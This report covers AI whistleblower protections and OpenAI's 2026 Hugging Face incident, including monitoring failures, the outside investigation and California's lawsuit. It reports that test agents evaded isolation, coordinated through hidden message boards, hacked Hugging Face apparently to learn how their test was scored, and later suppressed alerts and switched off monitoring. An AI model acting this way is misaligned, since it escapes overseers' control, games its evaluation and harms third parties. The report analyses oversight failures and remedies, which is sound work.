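Most US whistleblower protections for private-sector employees cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may be unable to name any law that the company is breaking, and so may not be protected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal statute covering any "substantial and specific" danger to the public protects only government employees. New York is the main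 state that protects private-sector employees who report such dangers.

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AI companies have to investigate leaks, so protections for employees who raise safety concerns have to work alongside those investigations.

### Frances Haugen's disclosures

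Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. She gave them to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September. In October she revealed her identity on television and testified before a Senate subcommittee.

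Her complaints to the SEC accused Facebook of misleading investors about harms it knew of, so they fell under securities law, which protects people who report such deception. No equivalent law protected an employee who reported only that a product was bad for teenagers.

The best-known documents were about Instagram. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the articles had misrepresented its research, and that many teenagers in the same studies found Instagram helpful. Because the documents were public, outsiders could examine both sides' claims.

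Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children after the first articles appeared. State attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. Facebook also closed some internal safety discussion groups to most of its staff, so fewer employees could find the kind of material Haugen had found. An AI researcher would find it harder to follow her example, because documents about a dangerous capability could help attackers as well as regulators.

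Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring pattern. Executives support a safety team for a while and then lose interest. Some of its members speak out, and the company reorganises the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article cites Timnit Gebru's firing from Google's AI ethics team as an example.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

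Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents containing the provision and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The evidence is unusually good because the agreements were in writing and OpenAI withdrew the terms. The agreements show that a company can silence people without disciplining anyone. Former staff who had signed could not explain why they were silent.

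Members of Congress then asked what protections remained. Warren and Trahan asked for details of OpenAI's rules on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. Senator Schatz's office noted in a letter that OpenAI's supplier code requires suppliers to have reporting channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI met the same standard.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

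- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no financial penalties for such criticism;
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

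OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline partly meets the second principle, but the signatories also wanted reports to reach people outside the company.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets one employee decide when the other routes have failed, and technical details cannot be taken back once they are public. But without it, managers can leave a report unanswered indefinitely. Fixed deadlines for answering reports would leave less room for disagreement, since both sides could see whether the company had answered in time.

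### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted governments to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, put the number of signatories at 1,386 in a post quoted by thezvi. She guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers.

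So many signatures make it hard for an employer to single out one signatory. But a public letter can include only what every signatory is free to say, so it is a poor way to report a specific danger in an unreleased model. This letter's influence is also hard to isolate, because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned with a widely read warning when Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed the idea of pacing in September.

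### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were discussing model designs that reason for longer while writing less down.

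Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

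At the time, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Korbak also argued inside the company that METR needed more access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

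On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

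On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied leaking to The Information and said they had kept board members and senior executives informed of their outside contacts. OpenAI replied the next day, in a statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described.

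| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | What is on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests and worked with outsiders | They broke clear rules on sensitive information | OpenAI has not published its findings |
| Did they share confidential information? | All three deny it | They mishandled information outside company procedures | Neither side has published proof, and Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters |
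| Did Signal matter? | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited the disappearing messages | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Both sides agree that staff used it |
| What about the executive's email? | Wang says she opened a message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem | Which rule Wang broke is unclear |
| What reasons did OpenAI give them? | Spoken ones, without details | It generally keeps employment matters private | Nobody has produced written reasons |

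Some of the evidence weakens the claim of retaliation. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from all three for some time. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. The dismissals followed a leak investigation, and a company has a legitimate interest in finding out who revealed the design of its best model.

Other evidence weakens OpenAI's account. Korbak says he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Privacy is a good reason not to tell the public why someone lost a job, but not a reason to keep the details from that person. OpenAI could have given him a date, a message and the rule he had broken without revealing anything to outsiders.

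Both accounts may be partly true. An investigator who searches the phones of people with many outside contacts is likely to find some breach of the rules, and managers may be less willing to forgive a critic for it. The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who had used Signal to message outsiders or had opened an email meant for someone else.

Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI led to similar disputes. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says this happened after he took security concerns to the board, but OpenAI denies that those concerns led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Three or four contested cases cannot establish a pattern of retaliation, but they are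 enough to justify independent review of such dismissals.

Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. But whatever OpenAI's reasons were, employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid everything the three did, including their permitted work with METR.

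The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop its outside evaluators, but it did not. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, although all three researchers consider the terms much weaker than Altman's promise, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One term restricts what the evaluator Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with staff.

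The twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter of 29 October also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the first US whistleblower rules written for AI developers. It forbids developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, an employee who reports that the company skipped a promised test doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger.

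The law covers a report only if it goes to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons for the dismissal.

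The main gap in SB 53 is its narrow definition of a covered employee. The law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors fall outside this definition, and an engineer on another team who notices a problem may too. Late amendments narrowed the group, as Winshell explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

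The three OpenAI researchers probably did the kind of work the law is meant to cover. Their warnings to managers about unreadable models could count as protected reports if the researchers reasonably believed that the danger was specific and catastrophic. Their conversations with METR and Redwood would not count, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports.

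A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic and no law forbids it. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these protections into private arbitration, but it offers no financial reward for reporting.

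Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but in July the Senate failed to open debate on that bill. In September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the protections again.

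### A reporting channel, step by step

A company can protect employees who raise safety concerns without waiting for Congress to act. The deadlines below are suggestions and are stricter than most legal minimums. The European Union's whistleblower directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, which is long enough for a developer to release a new model.

1. **Receiving the report.** The employee chooses between the head of internal audit and an outside ombudsman whom the board appoints. Neither works for the managers of the product. An anonymous reporter gets a code for exchanging messages with the recipient.
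2. **First response.** The recipient acknowledges the report within two working days. If it concerns a model that is running or about to launch, the recipient decides within 24 hours whether to ask for a pause.
3. **Choosing an investigator.** Nobody whom the report criticises can choose the investigator or see the reporter's name. The company preserves the relevant logs and messages.
4. **Written answer.** The employee gets a progress update every two weeks and a reasoned answer within 30 days.
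5. **Going past management.** The report goes to the board's safety committee automatically if the company misses a deadline or if the report concerns a senior executive. An employee who disagrees with the answer can also send it there. The committee hears the employee without executives in the room and replies within 14 days.
6. **Going outside.** The policy names the regulators that staff can contact at any stage and states that no company agreement prevents this.
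7. **Checking later discipline.** For a year after a report, the company can't dismiss, demote or move the reporter until the ombudsman has reviewed the written reasons and the employee has had a chance to answer them. In an emergency it can suspend the employee's access on full pay.
8. **Reporting totals.** Every quarter the board sees how many reports came in, on what subjects, how long they took, how many the investigators upheld and what happened to the people who made them.

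Suppose an engineer finds that monitoring is off during a series of security tests. She reports it, and within a day the head of internal audit asks the test team to stop. The team's director objects because the tests are behind schedule. He can still take his case to the safety committee, but the directors now know that the monitoring is off.

Such a channel will receive some mistaken reports, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might file a report for protection. The review in step 7 limits this misuse, because the ombudsman can approve a dismissal when the records show that the poor work came before the report. An anonymous channel also works badly in a small team, where the details of a problem may reveal who noticed it.

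### Written rules on talking to evaluators

The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic's agreement with METR is one possible template. The company told staff to share information with METR's embedded researchers, except in listed categories such as model architectures. A rule that permits everything outside a short list is easier to follow than one that requires approval for each conversation.

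The rules also have to define who counts as an evaluator. Greenblatt was both a METR contractor and the chief scientist of another organisation. An employee could reasonably have thought he was entitled to see a log in one role but not the other. A current list of evaluators and the subjects each is cleared to discuss would settle this.

Staff also need an approved messaging app. Disappearing messages protect people if someone steals a phone, but they also erase evidence that could clear an employee accused of leaking. The company can provide an encrypted service that keeps copies and let only internal audit open them, and only with the board committee's consent.

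Leak investigators need limits too, because an employee's personal phone may hold messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist. An outside lawyer can search the phone for the contacts and dates in question and pass on only what is relevant to the leak. If someone makes a first mistake in good faith, the policy can call for a correction before any punishment.

### Signs of retaliation and silence

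Companies rarely label retaliation as such in their records. A manager may give a critic a worse performance rating, take away a project, or enforce a rule that everyone else ignores. An auditor can compare each critic's ratings, pay and access before and after they raised a concern, and check how the company treated others who broke the same rule.

A few dismissals among employees who report concerns may be due to chance. If a company dismisses 2% of its staff each year and 30 people report concerns, chance would produce an average of 0.6 dismissals among them. Two or more would happen by chance about one year in eight, so the board could conclude little from them. Four or more would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the board would need an explanation. It would still have to read the files, because people who are already in trouble may be more likely to report.

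A low number of reports can mean that employees have few concerns or that they are afraid to raise them. A fall in reports soon after a prominent dismissal, while incidents continue at the same rate, suggests fear, as does a shift from signed reports to anonymous ones. After an incident, investigators can ask whether anybody had noticed the problem beforehand and, if so, why they did not report it. Evaluators can tell the board whether employees have stopped answering questions or begun bringing a lawyer to routine meetings.

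## Judging internal checks after an incident

After an incident, a reviewer can compare what a company's checks were supposed to do with what people did on particular days. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report, outside researchers read the records of the agents involved, and California later sued.

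OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools. It meant each one to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

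### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the message board | The news did not reach the leaders of incident response |
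| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the service | Responders found a break-in at administrator level | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | Staff who approved the restart | Agents were on the internet again by the next day |
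| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as it has said | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The public | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies, once they compared evidence | OpenAI blocked the test from running |
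| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | The public | |

Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know it existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the outage as a break-in to one service. Rebuilding that service happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon made another.

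California and OpenAI describe the discovery differently. The California Attorney General's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report dates its own alert to a day before the two companies made the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that they made it when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By OpenAI's dates, its security tools caught an intrusion into its own systems six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm that the two were linked.

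### How each check performed

| Check | Did it exist? | Did it raise an alarm? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff observing the agents | Yes | Yes, in late May | Not in time to affect the July decisions |
| Employees' warnings about poor monitoring | Yes | Yes, months earlier | Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast |
| Security alerts | Yes | Yes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Staff let the test run the first time, repaired and restarted the second time, and stopped it the third time |
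| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Yes, but not on these tests | No | There was no alarm to act on |
| Safeguards from OpenAI's public products | Yes, but not on these tests | No | There was no alarm to act on |
| Approval before a restart | Yes | No | OpenAI approved the restart |
| Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No public sign of one | It reviewed the repairs afterwards |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Unknown | It reviewed the response afterwards |
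| Internal audit of tests | Not publicly known | No | No |

The security alert of 27 June led responders to the right test two weeks before the attack, and they let the test continue. A hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned, so they may have taken the alert for a normal result. OpenAI's report gives their advice without their reasons. A reviewer would want to know whether they had the authority to stop the test, whom they consulted and how much delay stopping it would have caused. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts much of the blame on monitoring and governance, because staff had evidence of suspicious behaviour but missed the warnings.

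OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI was assessing its own monitors and had studied the incident while improving them.

To address that problem, OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, staff needed a reason to stop. The June alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause, but only if someone had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI was still writing its severity scale in August. If the scale rates odd behaviour during a hacking test as routine, responders could make the same decision again.

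Restarts need a similar rule. The tests resumed on 7 July because staff had closed the security hole they knew about, but the company did not yet understand what the agents had been doing together. OpenAI has promised to specify who can approve a restart. It could also require that this person work outside the team running the test and receive a written explanation of the cause.

### What OpenAI paused and whom it moved

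By 23 July OpenAI had recorded all work with the research model's family as shut down. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which was still in light use. Staff can stop a model only if they know where it is running, so a company needs a complete list of its running models before an incident.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, but did not say how many people it moved or for how long. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings. The pause is good evidence that safety concerns could hold up valuable work at OpenAI once another company had been attacked, but the decisions of late June and early July are better evidence of how it acted when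 harm was only a possibility.

Some of OpenAI's changes were in force by late August, including a requirement to monitor written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Others were still planned, including a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company also published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

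### Test incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Not For Private Gain describes these cases as accidents in which the companies left models in environments without proper isolation, and calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

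The cases call for different checks. If staff have left an environment open by mistake, an inspection before each test can find the error. OpenAI had tested its environment, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so it also needed someone to watch what the agents did inside.

Both companies made their disclosures after OpenAI did. They may have searched their old tests because of OpenAI's announcement, or they may already have known about the incidents. An incident report should therefore give the date staff first knew, as well as the date the company told the public and the affected organisations.

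### The outside investigation

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the study with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms of access as well as their findings.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but the investigators still relied on OpenAI for computing power, data and permission to return.

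The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. The extra visits considerably improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, it provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI also gave them the contents of the board, more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

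Most of the transcripts were very long, and three people could not read them in six days. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to find patterns and select passages for people to check. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which could make the attackers' conduct look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

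Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". Wijk and colleagues had already written that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The accounts of individual agents' behaviour warrant particular caution, because AI agents compiled several of them and the investigators could not read the transcripts closely enough to check what had happened.

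The agreed scope was a more serious limit for anyone judging OpenAI's internal checks. The seven questions covered which models took part, what their instructions were, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The period in scope began on 26 June, but almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could therefore establish a great deal about the agents but very little about the people supervising them. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the sighting in May, the advice in June and the restart in July.

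OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, apart from the gaps they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they had considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of their choices in drafting it, though they stand by their findings.

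METR had already published a description of a full investigation. It would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes addressed the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower study could establish the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI were a first study of this narrower kind. OpenAI later dismissed METR's main contact there, and in November it agreed to further work with outside evaluators.

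### California's complaint

Several states questioned OpenAI in August, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation and issued its own subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company the Foundation controls. It claims that they broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on these claims.

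| What California alleges | What OpenAI has said | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised constant oversight of its tests but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | It missed early signals, and some monitors did not run on these tests | Whether it knew its safeguards were inadequate and misled the public |
| The attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety | The attack resulted from a rare combination of events | What OpenAI's priorities were, and whether it could have foreseen the attack |
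| OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Every major AI laboratory has identified this kind of problem | What counts as losing control, and how serious each case was |
| OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages | It has engaged constructively with the state | Whether its answers were adequate |

OpenAI's own reports support much of the first allegation where it concerns missed signs, but the state still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks.

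California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. It also asks for the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 cases, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's testing is likely to matter more than the penalties.

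Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, called the company's response to the attack "an extensive and transparent effort". He cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has disclosed some information through the reports, but the state's complaint about subpoenas concerns material the company has not published.

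### Whether one incident reveals a culture

Even a careful company can have a serious incident, and scattered warnings look like an obvious pattern in hindsight. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible test tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The company also disclosed its role the day after discovering it, showed outsiders unedited records and delayed its largest training run, all of which are hard to reconcile with indifference to risk.

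But this one incident includes several decisions, made by different people over more than a month. A team's observation did not reach the people who needed it, responders let a test continue, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding a break-in. It also ran them without its best monitors, although employees had reportedly warned executives about monitoring. Work continued each time, much as NASA's managers kept flying the shuttle despite foam strikes before the Columbia accident. Shared habits or incentives explain these decisions better than bad luck does. The sample is biased, though, because the public hears only about the alarms that OpenAI mishandled.

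The conditions for the attack were also less rare than OpenAI suggests. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded the cheating.

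The count of 80 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that searches harder finds more cases and one batch of tests can involve tens of thousands of agents. It would be more useful to know how staff discovered each case, how long the agents kept running and who decided what to do. If staff stopped the agents quickly in most cases, July was an exception, but if they usually let the agents carry on, the state's claim about culture would be much stronger.

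According to the complaint, OpenAI later reported, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI disclosed this itself, so it appears to have become more open about such problems, but it had not yet solved them.

The evidence indicates that in mid-2026 OpenAI tended to let its hacking tests continue when the warnings were ambiguous, but the reason is less clear. The most direct evidence of commercial pressure is the executives' reported reply to the employees' warnings, which the public knows only second-hand. Internal messages and launch schedules could settle the question, and the lawsuit may make some of them public.

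### Questions to ask after any incident

METR's list for investigators focuses on the model and its training. A reviewer of the company's checks also has to ask about people, and should ask for records made at the time, because people's memories change to fit what happened later.

1. Who first noticed a sign of the problem, on what date, and whom did they tell?
2. Which checks did not cover this work, and who decided to leave them out?
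3. After each alarm, who had the power to stop the work, and what reason did they give for continuing?
4. Who approved any restart, and what did they believe had caused the problem?
5. Did the company discover the harm itself, or did it need the victim's help?
6. When did the board first hear of the earlier warnings, and from whom?
7. Did training reward the behaviour, and will the planned changes remove that cause?
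8. Could the same behaviour have done more damage under other conditions?
9. Who chose the records that outside investigators saw, and which questions did the company exclude?
10. Which promised changes are in use today, and who outside the responsible team has tested them?
11. What has happened since to the employees who gave warnings or helped the investigators?
12. How many similar cases ended without harm, and did staff stop the work in those?

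## What outside checks have achieved at platforms and in other industries

Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face attack only after it had done harm, and they and OpenAI had agreed in advance which questions to leave out. A company could instead open its safety work to regular outside checks before anything goes wrong. Platforms, listed companies and polluting factories have had such checks for years, and while some of the checks were close to worthless, others changed what companies did.

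### The case for outside checks

A company that tests its own product decides which tests to run, how hard to try and what counts as a pass. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, as complaining that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even honest staff can get this wrong, because they tend to look for dangers they have already thought of and are working to their employer's launch date.

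Outsiders can't make up for this by reading the published results more carefully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives a test's exact conditions, and that readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Publishing everything would reveal some details that help attackers or rivals. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

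The third argument is that audits could help careful developers compete. Suppose two developers have similar models and one spends three extra months on testing. Both tell customers that they tested thoroughly. Customers can't tell which company did more, so the careful one loses three months of sales and gains no trust. If a credible auditor confirmed the extra work, buyers, insurers and investors could reward it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make investors and customers more confident, but nobody has yet measured such an effect at an AI developer. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business from regular audits.

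### The case against

An auditor who wants a contract renewed has a reason to please the client. Psychologists who study auditors have suggested that greed isn't the only problem, because people closely involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial. The pool of experts in advanced AI is also small, so many auditors would have worked for a developer or hope to work for one. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, but these would shrink the pool further.

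The most common complaint about existing audits is that they are box-ticking. Checking that a company has a policy is quicker and causes fewer arguments than checking whether the policy works. Audit results can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues accept that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it.

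Every auditor with access to a model's weights or training methods is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers, usually under strict contracts, so the risk is manageable for most material. The risk is harder to accept for model weights, because a company can't get back a stolen copy.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. In 2011 an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) predicted that a privacy audit of Google or Facebook might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Facebook's revenue was $55.8 billion in 2018. The same bill would be a much greater burden for a small developer, so strict audit rules could help its larger rivals.

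The most serious objection is false reassurance, which can make a bad audit worse than none. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, warns that people may share more personal information if they believe a regulator is protecting it. Similarly, a government that trusts a weak AI audit might delay a law it would otherwise have passed.

### When the company writes the test

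Facebook's privacy assessments are the closest platform precedent for an audit of an AI developer's safety framework. In 2011 the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. David Vladeck, who then headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would come in and make sure Google and Facebook were keeping their privacy commitments.

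The accounting firm PwC did the work for Facebook. Facebook's managers first wrote a set of assertions about their own programme. Facebook (2015) told the regulator that there were nine assertions in 2015, supported by 61 controls, which are specific procedures such as training new employees. PwC interviewed staff, observed them and inspected documents to see whether the controls were operating. It then gave an opinion on what PwC (2017) called "Management's Assertion".

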